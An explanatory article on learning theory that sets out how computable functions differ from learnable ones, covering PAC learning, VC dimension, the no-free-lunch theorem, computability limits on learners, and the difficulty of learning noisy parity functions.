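# Learning computable functions in practice: data requirements, computational cost and ambiguous answers

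## What is the difference between computable, learnable and learnable in practice?

Machine learning is a way of getting a program from examples instead of writing it by hand. To build a spam filter, engineers collect messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, and run a procedure that adjusts a program until its answers agree with the marks. Learning theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, studies when this works, including how many examples the procedure needs, how long it has to run, and how often the finished program will be wrong about messages that nobody has marked. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, studies the more basic question of which functions a program can calculate at all. Knowing that a function is computable is of limited use to an engineer, because the program may exist even though nobody knows it and no practical amount of data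 and computing would find it.

### Computable functions

A function assigns exactly one output to every permitted input. It is a *computable function* if some program halts with the right output on every permitted input. For example, whether a year is a leap year is a computable function of the year. A one-line program can check that the year is divisible by 4 and, if it is a multiple of 100, that it is also divisible by 400.

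For an example that calls for judgement, let the inputs be all letters of condolence of up to 2,000 characters, and let the output be "yes" for a tactful letter and "no" for a tactless one. That function is computable too, though in a rather empty sense. There are only finitely many letters of that length, and any assignment of answers to finitely many inputs has a program: one that stores the whole assignment as a table and looks up the row. (Functions that no program computes do exist, but they need infinitely many inputs. The best known takes any program and returns whether that program ever halts.)

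One problem is that the table would be impractically large. The other is that each possible way of marking the letters gives a different computable function, and the theory of computation doesn't determine which one should be called "tactful". The rules of the calendar define which years are leap years, but for the letters, somebody has to decide whose verdict counts and what happens when two sensible readers disagree.

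### Four claims about a function

The inference "a program could do it, so an AI system can learn it" slides over four separate claims:

1. A program for the function exists.
2. A neural network of some size can represent it.
3. Some finite number of examples is enough to identify it, at least approximately.
4. A learner that somebody can actually run finds it, with data and computing time that somebody can afford.

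People often mistake the claim that a model can represent a function for the claim that it can learn it. A neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple curve, and sums the results again. The units that apply the curve make up a "hidden layer", and training adjusts the weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded cube of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. Such results are called *universal approximation* theorems.

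For yes-or-no functions of a string of bits, one can see the result without any analysis. A network can have one hidden unit for each string whose answer is "yes", with weights that make the unit respond only to that string, and an output that adds up the responses. This network represents the function exactly, but nothing has been learned, because whoever set the weights needed the complete table of answers. For strings of 20 bits, that table has 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries.

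Enough capacity is also easy to provide. Each of the 1,048,576 (2^20) strings can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^20) different functions. A network with w 64-bit weights has at most 2^(64w) settings, so it needs at least 16,384 weights to be able to represent every function, and current networks have billions.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Random Sparse Lifts* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2025) measures this gap by comparing two network widths. The "approximation number" is the smallest width at which suitable weights exist. The "learning number" is the width from which gradient descent reaches such weights with high probability from a random start. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the paper analyses a continuous idealisation of it. The learning number can be orders of magnitude larger than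 the approximation number, and at widths between the two, training may well miss the suitable weights. The analysis also assumes that training has access to the true average error over all inputs, as if data were unlimited, so a shortage of examples is an additional obstacle.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but even they accept that representational capacity is not the limiting factor. They object that universal approximation presupposes a stable mapping from inputs to outputs. Such a mapping plainly exists for identifying leap years, but the objection has some force for writing tactful letters, because the mapping has to come from people who may disagree or change their minds.

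A learner can fail to identify the true rule even when examples are plentiful. Suppose it is told, for every year from 1901 to 2099, whether that year is a leap year. The rule "four divides the year" fits all 199 examples, because 2000 was a leap year. The true rule fits them too, so the data don't favour it. Whether this matters depends on how the rule will be used, since the short rule makes no mistake until 2100. A definition of learning has to specify how such cases are treated.

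### Probably approximately correct learning

The modern definition of learnability is based on the one in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant took learning to mean acquiring a program without being explicitly programmed. He had in mind skills like recognising a table, which people have without being able to state the algorithm. His definition allows the learned program to be wrong on a small share of inputs. It also allows the learner to fail outright with a small probability, because examples arrive by chance and a sample can be very unrepresentative.

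Valiant uses an urn of marbles as an illustration. If every marble is of a different kind, a small sample gives almost no information about the rest. If there are only S kinds, then with probability above 1 − 1/h, the kinds still unseen after 2h(S + ln h) draws together make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten kinds and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, regardless of how common each kind is.

Valiant used a single number h for both concessions. Writers today use two, ε and δ, and call the framework *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner starts with a *hypothesis class* H, the set of candidate functions it considers. Each example pairs an input, drawn independently from an unknown source, with the answer of the *target*, the unknown function. H is PAC learnable if some learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a function that errs on at most a fraction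 ε of new inputs from the same source. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every source and every target in H. The smallest such number is the *sample complexity* of the class.

The definition applies only when future inputs come from the same source as the training data. The learner that has settled on "four divides the year" meets it perfectly if its future inputs are the birth years of living people, but the definition doesn't cover how the learner handles the year 2100. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour comes from a process that keeps changing, so the inputs met in use never follow the distribution of the training data. Where they are right about a task, the PAC guarantee no longer applies, though the learner may still succeed. How far the inputs drift is an empirical question for each task and can't be proved in advance.

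The definition so far is *realizable*, meaning that it assumes some function in H makes no errors. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Each function in H is a rectangle in the colour-softness plane that labels papayas inside it "tasty" and those outside it "not tasty". Realizable learning assumes that some rectangle contains all the tasty papayas and no others, which is doubtful, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. *Agnostic* learning drops this assumption and requires only that the learned function's error be within ε of the lowest error in H. If the best rectangle misjudges 15% of papayas, a learned function that misjudges 16% meets this requirement at ε = 0.01, so agnostic learning guarantees a low error only when some function in H has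 a low error.

Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Textbooks now tend to define learnability by the number of examples alone and treat time separately. The distinction matters because some classes need few examples but, on standard cryptographic assumptions, have no fast learner, as Worrell describes in the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory*. Below, "learnable" refers only to the number of examples, and "learnable in practice" also covers computing time and the budget.

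### The bound for a finite class

We can work out how many examples are enough for a finite class H if H contains the target and the learner returns any function in H that agrees with all m examples. We call a function bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

- A bad function agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε.
- It agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
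- H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
- This chance is at most δ as soon as m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a class of a thousand functions needs 991 examples and a class of a million needs 1,682. Giving up the realizable assumption increases the requirement far more. The agnostic bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 212,000 examples for the class of a thousand functions. Most of the increase comes from the ε², because telling a function that errs 15% of the time from one that errs 16% of the time takes many more trials than catching an error in one that should never err.

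### A table with a million rows

Suppose all we know about the target is that it is a yes-or-no function of 20 bits. Then H has to contain all 2^(2^20) such functions, and ln|H| is 2^20 × ln 2, or about 727,000. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 73 million examples, or about 69 for each of the 1,048,576 rows in the function's complete table.

The bound has to hold for every source, and for most sources it overestimates the number of draws needed. Consider a learner that memorises each row it sees and guesses the others at random. If all strings are equally likely, its average error falls to 1% after about 4.1 million random draws, when it has seen 98% of the table. If the source returns the same string 95% of the time, the learner needs about 19 million draws. In both cases, it is right only half the time on rows it has not seen. Memorising is all that this class permits, which is feasible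 at 20 bits because the table is small, but not at 300 bits, where the table has more rows than the observable universe has atoms.

### No free lunch

Averaged over all 2^(2^20) functions, every learner errs on exactly 50% of unseen rows, the same as tossing a coin. Suppose a learner has seen half a million different rows and is asked about a new one. All the functions can be sorted into pairs, so that the two functions in a pair agree on every row except the new one. The learner sees the same examples whichever of the two is the target, so it gives the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies even to the largest neural network.

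This is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in a version that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a related theorem about single tasks instead of averages. For any learner that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a target and a source on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The fractions come from the same pairing. Averaged over targets, the learner is right on only half of the unseen inputs, which make up at least half of all inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4 for some target. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of at least 1/4 must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out this proof in a form that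 a computer can check line by line. Another learner succeeds on the same task, for instance one that considers only the right function, but the theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every task.

### VC dimension and inductive bias

The pairing argument works only if the class contains both members of each pair. *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how far the argument still applies to a smaller class. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

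Let H contain the functions that answer "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it. Intervals can produce all four labellings of the points 1 and 2, by containing both points, only 1, only 2, or neither. If we add the point 3, no interval can produce the labelling yes, no, yes, because an interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. The same is true of any other three points. So the VC dimension of H is 2, even though there are infinitely many intervals.

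A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable, in both the realizable and agnostic senses, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d/ε in the realizable case, up to a factor of ln(1/ε), and to d/ε² in the agnostic case. The class of all yes-or-no functions on 20 bits shatters its whole set of inputs, so its VC dimension is 2^20, the number of rows in each function's truth table.

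Some classes of neural networks are PAC learnable and others are not. For a fixed network with ω weights whose units output only yes or no, Worrell proves that the VC dimension d is at most 2ω log₂(eω), or about 43 million for a million weights. Universal approximation depends on allowing networks of any width, but the collection of all such networks can fit any labelling of any finite set of inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and it is not PAC learnable.

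A learner therefore has to favour some functions over others before it sees any data. Its *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well. One kind is the choice of a small hypothesis class, which reduces the number of examples needed but raises the risk that no function in the class approximates the target well. Another is a preference for simple functions within a large class, which leads to bounds that depend on the length of the shortest program for the target instead of ln|H|.

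Whether such a preference helps depends on which targets occur in practice. The no-free-lunch average gives every table equal weight, and nearly all tables are noise. Fewer than one in 2^99 has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the table itself. To test whether real data are like this, Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on standard datasets of labelled photographs and used the trained networks to compress the labels. The labels shrank far more than random ones could, even after counting the size of the network. Networks designed for images also did well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that had been rearranged into pictures, so some of the useful bias carries over between different subjects. The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore not a good argument against learning in general. This evidence is less relevant to the condolence letters, because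 in all these datasets somebody had already supplied an answer to count as correct.

A computable function can be unlearnable in practice for three reasons. Learning it may take more examples than anyone can collect. There may be enough examples, but finding a function that fits them may take too long. Or nobody may be able to specify which outputs are correct, so there is no agreed standard for counting errors.

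## How many examples does it take to learn an arbitrary computable function?

The class of all computable functions has infinite VC dimension, so no single number of examples is enough for every function in it, but the number needed can vary with the target. Targets are usually measured by *program length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function. At most 2,047 programs have ten bits or fewer, so if one of them computes the target, a modest number of examples should rule out those that don't.

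### The shortest program that fits

Suppose a learner returns the shortest program that halts on every input and answers every training example correctly. If the target has a program of 1,000 bits, the learner never returns a longer one, because the target's own program qualifies. There are 2^1001 − 1 strings of at most 1,000 bits, so the learner chooses from at most that many programs and the finite-class bound applies. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (1001 × ln 2 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. Each further bit of program length adds about 69 examples.

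Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) prove the bound this way in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*. The learner doesn't need to know the target program's length in advance, and the number of examples needed doesn't depend on input length. For a function of 20 bits with a 1,000-bit program, 70,000 examples are enough instead of 73 million, and they cover at most 7% of the rows in its table. For 300-bit inputs, 70,000 examples are still enough.

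Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A translator from one language to another is a program of fixed length, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator.

### Why no algorithm can follow this rule

To return the shortest program that fits, the learner has to rule out all the shorter ones. It can reject some because they answer a training example wrongly, but others will still be running. Consider a short program that ignores its input, searches for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and answers "yes" if it finds one. If every training answer is "yes", this program fits the data only if the conjecture is false; otherwise it runs forever. The learner would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether to reject the program, and making this decision for every program would require solving the halting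 problem, which no algorithm can do. Setting a fixed time limit doesn't solve this, because the learner may abandon the right program.

For any single length, a suitable algorithm exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. There are finitely many programs of up to 1,000 bits, so a learner with a stored list of those that always halt could follow the shortest-program rule with 70,000 examples. But no procedure can produce the list for every length. A cleverer algorithm that doesn't always choose the shortest program might still work at all lengths with a similar number of examples.

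### Ryabko's theorem

In *On computability of pattern recognition problems*, Ryabko (2005) proved that no algorithm can learn every target from a number of examples bounded by a computable function of the target's program length. Each target in his setting is a yes-or-no function of strings of one fixed length, so it can be written as a finite, though possibly enormous, table. For any computable learner and any computable function β, such as β(k) = 2^k or 2^(2^k), every sufficiently large k has a target with a program of at most k bits for which the learner needs more than β(k) examples to reduce its error to 5%.

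Letting the learner choose its own examples doesn't help, because Ryabko's theorem covers every selection of training inputs, including the most informative one. The theorem measures error with equal weight on every row of the table.

The proof shows that if a computable learner kept within some computable bound β, it would make possible a method of data compression that can't exist.

1. Take any string of m bits and treat it as a table of answers, in which the first bit answers the first input, the second bit answers the second, and so on.
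2. Run the learner on every possible selection of √m rows, until some selection leaves it with errors on at most 5% of the table.
3. Record the selected rows, their order and their answers, and also record which rows the learner gets wrong. Leave out all the other rows, since anyone who has the learner can regenerate them. With Ryabko's code, a table of 1,048,576 bits shrinks to about 940,000.
4. If no selection works, keep the string as it is and add one bit to mark this.

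By assumption, this compressor shortens every long string that has a sufficiently short description, because such a string is a table with a short program. But any lossless compressor fails to shorten infinitely many strings. Suppose we list these failures, shortest first, and pick number 10^(10^10). It has at least 33 billion bits, because there are too few shorter strings to fill the earlier places in the list. Yet the phrase "failure number 10^(10^10) of this compressor", together with the compressor's fixed-length code, describes it completely. The compressor therefore fails to shorten a string that has a very short description. Larger numbers with short names make the gap between the string's length and its description's length as large as the argument requires, which contradicts the assumption.

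The number of examples is still finite. Only finitely many programs have at most k bits, so there is a largest table among their targets, and even a learner that just memorises rows will eventually have seen enough of it. But no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number from k. Ryabko's result also concerns long-run growth. It doesn't establish the program length at which a given learner starts to need so many examples, so it is no evidence that ordinary short programs are hard to learn.

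### A learner that decides when to stop

Ryabko's learner doesn't choose how many examples it receives. In *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, Soloveichik (2008) instead let the learner keep asking for examples until it has seen enough. His target functions give a yes-or-no answer for every finite string of bits, so the learner can no longer memorise a table of answers. He proved three results about this setting.

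First, a computable learner for all these functions exists. It goes through a list of all programs, including those that sometimes fail to halt, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always halt. Since it can't wait for any one program to finish, it uses *dovetailing*. In round one it runs the first step of program 1. In each later round it runs the next step of every program it has already started and the first step of one new program. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and a program that never halts can't block the rest.

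The learner returns the first program to pass its test, and programs further down the list have to pass longer tests. Program number i must answer

m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε

examples correctly, rounded up. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 350 examples for the first program, 1,731 for the thousandth and 3,113 for the millionth. The lengthening is necessary because the learner may test any number of programs, and each test carries some risk of passing a bad one. With these lengths, the risk for program i is at most 6δ/(π²i²), and the risks for all programs together add up to δ. The target's own program is somewhere on the list and always passes, so the learner always stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program it returns errs, or fails to halt, on less than a fraction ε of new inputs.

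This learner may use far more examples than it needs. If the right program is near the top of the list but takes a very long time to run, the learner has to start testing later programs before that one finishes, and later programs require more examples. Soloveichik's second result is that every computable learner has this problem in some form. For each learner, there is a single target for which no limit on the number of examples holds for all sources of inputs. With that target, at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for any number m, some source makes the learner use more than m examples with a probability of about 88%.

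The target achieves this by simulating the learner. Its program divides its inputs into blocks of d strings, where each string encodes the block's settings (ε, δ, m and d) and its own position in the block. Given a string, the program goes through all 2^d ways of labelling that block. For each labelling, it runs the learner on every possible sequence of m examples from the block and calculates the probability that the learner requests more examples. It then picks the labelling that makes this probability highest and outputs the label that labelling gives the string. This takes a finite number of steps, so the target is computable.

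By the no-free-lunch argument, a learner that stops after m examples does no better than chance on the unseen strings, averaged over all labellings. For at least one labelling, it can therefore meet its accuracy guarantee only if it usually draws more than m examples. For m = 1 million and a block of 100 million strings, Soloveichik's formula gives a probability of at least 87.9% that the learner draws more than 1 million examples for such a labelling.

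The third result shows that the examples contain enough information and that the obstacle comes entirely from requiring the learner to be an algorithm. Suppose the learner could consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program halts on a given input. The learner could then test the programs one at a time, skip any that would run forever, and stop no later than the target's own program. It would need at most m(i) examples, where i is the target's place on the list, whatever the source of inputs. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 139,000. The trick for defeating the learner no longer works, because no computable target can simulate a learner with an oracle.

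### Small classes that no algorithm can learn

Both theorems are about learning all computable functions at once. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the trouble can remain even for a class of finite VC dimension, which is learnable in the ordinary sense. The paper introduced *computable PAC learning*, which keeps the PAC definition but requires the learner to be an algorithm that returns a program.

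One of their counterexamples builds the halting problem into the class. All programs are numbered, and the class contains one function for each program i. That function outputs "yes" on 2i, and also on 2i + 1 if program i halts when it receives its own number as input. It outputs "no" on everything else. Each function is trivially computable, since it outputs "yes" on at most two inputs, and the VC dimension of the class is 1. If a learner receives only the input 2i, repeatedly labelled "yes", just one function in the class fits. If the learner has to return a function from the class, that function's output on 2i + 1 reveals whether program i halts, so the learner can't be an algorithm.

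This counterexample relies on requiring the learner to return a member of the class, which PAC learning in general doesn't do. A learner that may return any function with at most two "yes" answers can learn this class. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, proved that even computable learners with this freedom can't learn another class, also of VC dimension 1. That class has a function for each number s, which answers "yes" to x if program x halts on its own number within s steps. An algorithm that learned the class could be turned into one that takes n programs and outputs a pattern of halting and not halting that no function in the class produces. But one can write n programs that compute the pattern this algorithm outputs for them, then halt or run forever to match it. The function for a large enough s then produces that pattern, which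 is a contradiction. Soloveichik's proof also uses a program that computes what the learner would do.

Sterkenburg also showed when a class has a learner that always returns a member of the class and needs a number of examples that an algorithm can calculate in advance. Such a learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and some algorithm can find, for any set of examples, a function in the class that makes the fewest errors on them. When the VC dimension is finite, such an algorithm is enough to learn the class. It is also necessary, because the learner can be used to build one. Given n examples, the algorithm treats them as the entire source of data, runs the learner on every possible sample from this source at an accuracy finer than 1/n, and keeps the function with the fewest errors on the n examples. Error rates on n examples are multiples of 1/n, so a rate less than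 1/n above the lowest possible rate must equal it.

*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives the matching condition for learners that may return any program. If a class has VC dimension d, every set of d + 1 inputs has at least one labelling that no function in the class produces. A computable learner exists exactly when, for some fixed number k, an algorithm can find such a labelling for every set of k inputs. The paper also constructs a class that computable learners can learn while returning only its members, but for which the number of examples needed grows faster than any computable function of the accuracy. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends the condition from yes-or-no answers to any finite set of labels.

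All of these counterexamples refer to a numbering of programs or proofs, so we wouldn't expect them to arise in practical problems such as spam filtering. In *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) argue that this is no accident. They call a class natural if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, such as which program is number 5. The class of half-planes is natural in this sense, but the halting classes are not. Informally, their main theorem is that a natural class has a computable learner if it is PAC learnable and some algorithm can list its functions.

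The formal theorem applies when every program, including the learner, has access to an oracle. Two oracles are equivalent if each can compute the other, and a natural class should contain the same functions whichever of the two is used. Classes with this property always have a computable learner once the oracle is powerful enough. In the revised version, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2025) describe the step from this result to ordinary computers as heuristic. It relies on the observation that proofs about natural objects usually remain valid when an oracle is added. The 2024 version also contains an exception, a kind of natural class that can't be listed and has no computable learner, though nobody is likely to want to learn such a class.

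So computability is probably not a serious obstacle to learning the hypothesis classes that people use. But the theorem applies only to classes that are PAC learnable. The class of all computable functions isn't, and the results of Ryabko and Soloveichik still hold for it.

### Limiting the running time

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* by considering only programs limited in both length and number of steps. They point out that a function whose program runs for an unlimited time is useless for making predictions.

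To count such programs, they use Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A machine has S internal states and can read 0, 1 or a blank. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies the next state, whether to write 0 or 1, and whether to move left, move right or stay put. The table has 3S entries with 6S options each, so there are (6S)^(3S) possible tables. Every machine runs for the same number of steps T, whether or not it would ever have halted by itself, and its answer is the last symbol it writes.

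Joshi and colleagues use the bound 2(ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where |F| is the number of tables. A machine with 100 states has one of 600^300 tables, so ln|F| is about 1,919. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 384,000 examples are enough. (The finite-class bound without the factor of 2 gives half as many.) The number of steps isn't part of the calculation, so the figure is the same whether the machines run for a thousand steps or a trillion.

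A time limit also turns the shortest-program rule into an algorithm. The learner runs each candidate program up to the limit, rejects it if it has not produced an output, and moves on to the next. Pinon and colleagues note that any computable limit works, and suggest 2^(2^(2^n)) steps for inputs of n bits. Even with a limit this large, the number of examples needed is linear in program length for all targets that run within it.

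This is compatible with Ryabko's theorem because the targets that break the linear bound for such a learner all take longer to run than its time limit allows. Soloveichik's targets are also this slow. To answer a single question about the block of 100 million strings, the target must go through 2^(100 million) labellings and, for each one, simulate the learner on up to 10^(8 million) sequences of examples. The time limit also deals with the halting classes, although the number of examples then depends on the length of the target's program instead of being the same for the whole class.

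These results remove the objection that learning short programs takes too many examples. They don't provide a usable method, because no computer can try all 600^300 (about 10^833) tables one by one.

### Programs compared with circuits

Most machine learning adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching for short programs, and such a network can need far more bits to describe the same function. Joshi and colleagues note that any function a program computes in T steps has a circuit with roughly T gates. A learner that represents functions as circuits may therefore need more examples as the running time grows, a problem that representing them as programs avoids.

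Pinon and colleagues calculated how much difference this can make by comparing a learner that picks the shortest program with one that picks the circuit with the shortest description. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. Their results also apply to neural networks that use each weight only once. The guarantees that the description-length bound provides for circuits can't be better than those for programs by more than a constant factor, since a program can contain a description of a circuit and the instructions for running it.

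In the other direction, the difference can be large if running time has no practical limit. For some targets, the circuit learner then needs more examples by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^n/n, where n is the number of input bits. But the program for such a target goes through all functions of n bits until it finds one that no small circuit approximates, which takes far too long to be practical.

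For programs that run in polynomial time, the factor is at least nearly proportional to n. Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is an example. One short program computes parity for strings of every length, so the number of examples the program learner needs stays constant as n grows. A circuit for parity has to read all n bits, because flipping any bit changes the answer. With far fewer than n examples, some circuit that ignores at least one bit will fit the data and have a shorter description. The circuit learner will choose that circuit, which is right on exactly half of all strings.

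Whether the factor can grow much faster than n for programs of this kind is related to well-known problems in complexity theory. Pinon and colleagues show that the description-length bound gives a factor of at most about n^c × (log n)² for programs that run in n^c steps. They also prove that if the true factor never grows faster than roughly n, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

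These comparisons exaggerate the disadvantage of many current networks, because those networks apply the same weights at many positions of the input, which makes them more like a program with a loop. Still, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found a clear difference in practice in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They asked a language model to propose short programs that might explain a set of labelled examples, ran each program, and kept the one with the fewest errors on examples they had held back. On tasks such as parity, recognising palindromes and testing whether a number is prime, this often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, often fitted the same data when trained from scratch but failed on new inputs.

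Program length alone can't explain why so few examples were enough. With δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound guarantees 95% accuracy from 200 examples only if the learner chooses among at most about 1,100 candidates, and a 128-character alphabet already allows 16,384 two-character strings. The language model's own training had covered ideas like parity and primality, so the programs it proposed were mostly plausible. That training supplied much of the information that would otherwise have had to come from more examples.

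## Why can a function stay out of reach when the examples suffice?

Even when the examples are enough to identify the target function, trying every candidate can take far too long, as it does for 100-state Turing machines. Sometimes a shortcut avoids this search. Parity functions are the standard test case because they have a very good shortcut that fails when some labels are wrong.

A parity function depends on a fixed set of positions in a string of bits. Its output is "yes" if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and "no" otherwise. The learner knows that the target is a parity function, but not which positions it depends on. A string of 100 bits has 2^100 possible sets of positions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and each set gives a different function.

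Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. Some position is relevant to one function but not the other, and flipping the bit there changes only one of the two answers. The flip therefore sorts all strings into pairs, with the functions agreeing on one string in each pair and disagreeing on the other. A wrong parity thus has a 1/2 chance of fitting one random example and a 2^(−110) chance of fitting 110 of them. The chance that at least one wrong candidate fits them all is below 1 in 1,000, so 110 correctly labelled examples almost certainly rule out every function except the target.

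### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

The shortcut is to treat each example as an equation. For strings of three bits, the unknowns c₁, c₂ and c₃ are each 1 if the corresponding position is relevant and 0 if it isn't. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the example 110 with the label "yes" means c₁ + c₂ = 1. If 011 is also a "yes" and 111 is a "no", then c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Adding the first and last equations cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any number of unknowns. With 100 unknowns, it takes about a million elementary steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

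Now suppose that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A few hundred examples still contain enough information. Among 300, the target disagrees with about 30 labels and a typical wrong parity with about 150. The chance that any of the 2^100 wrong parities disagrees with 45 or fewer is below 1 in 100,000. A learner could therefore return the parity with the fewest disagreements, but checking all the candidates at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

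Elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) shows that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. At 10% noise, the sum is right 82% of the time for two labels, 55% for ten and 50.0007% for fifty. With 100 unknowns, elimination typically combines about fifty equations for each answer.

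At this size, the learner can still find the function by picking 100 of the 300 examples at random, solving them as if every label were correct, testing the solution on the other 200, and starting again if it fails. Roughly one selection in 400,000 contains no wrong label, and an ordinary computer can try that many in minutes. With 1,000 bits, the learner needs only ten times as many examples, about 3,000, but fewer than one selection in 10^45 is free of wrong labels, so the search is no longer feasible.

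Blum and colleagues found a method that adds fewer labels together. The learner cuts every string into blocks and sorts the examples into groups that agree on the last block. Adding one member of a group to each of the others turns that block into zeros. The learner repeats this block by block until only the first is left. Some of the resulting strings are a single 1 followed by zeros, and the label of such a string is a noisy reading of c₁. With five blocks, each string is a sum of 16 examples, so its label is right 51.4% of the time, and a majority vote over thousands of these labels determines c₁. The learner finds the other positions by rotating the strings.

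This saving requires far more data. The learner has to draw about 8 × 10^60 examples to find enough that agree on a block of 200 bits. With the best block size, the method needs 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n bits and about as many examples. Trying every candidate takes 2^n steps, so the improvement is small.

### Statistical queries

Most learning algorithms compute averages over many examples rather than solving equations, which makes them much less sensitive to a few wrong labels. Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* model in the 1990s to describe them. In this model, the learner names a property of labelled examples, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is yes", and receives the probability of that property, accurate to within some tolerance τ. It never receives an individual example. An algorithm working with real data can estimate this probability from about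 1/τ² examples. Blum and colleagues note that any efficient learner of this kind can also work with randomly flipped labels, because the flips distort the averages in a predictable way.

Training a network by gradient descent fits this description fairly well. At each step, the training procedure computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error on each example in a batch, and averages over the batch. So each step amounts to one statistical query per weight, and the batch size determines the tolerance. The match isn't exact, because a real batch has random sampling error, whereas the statistical query model permits any error within the tolerance, including the one least helpful to the learner.

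For parities, these averages contain almost no information. Suppose 10 of 100 positions are relevant. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 such sets, and 55 clean random examples are enough to identify the right one. But any wrong parity agrees with the target on exactly half of all strings, whether it has nine of the ten positions right or none. A learner that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score therefore gets no guidance until it has the whole set.

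Asking about other properties helps little, because different parities are uncorrelated and so no single property can be noticeably correlated with many of them. For any query with tolerance τ, the same default answer is accurate enough for all but at most 1/(4τ²) parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, one query can therefore rule out at most 250,000 candidates, and working through all 1.7 × 10^13 candidates takes about 69 million queries. A tolerance of 0.00001 reduces that to about 7,000 queries, but estimating each answer so precisely takes about 10 billion examples. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so the bound limits total computation more than the number of steps.

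Blum and colleagues cite a general theorem of the same kind. If a class contains d functions that are nearly uncorrelated with each other, a statistical query learner needs either at least d^(1/3)/2 queries or a tolerance finer than the inverse of that number to do even slightly better than guessing. The theorem depends on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to statistical query learners. It doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which uses the exact labels of individual examples and therefore fails when they are noisy. It doesn't cover the block method either. When a parity's relevant positions all lie among the first log n × log log n bits, up to a constant factor, the block method runs in polynomial time despite the noise, which no statistical query learner can do.

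### Networks trained on parities

Neural networks do learn small cases. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions. Each step used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 examples. The networks ranged from a single unit with an unusual activation curve to ordinary networks with 1,000 hidden units. For every combination of settings, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

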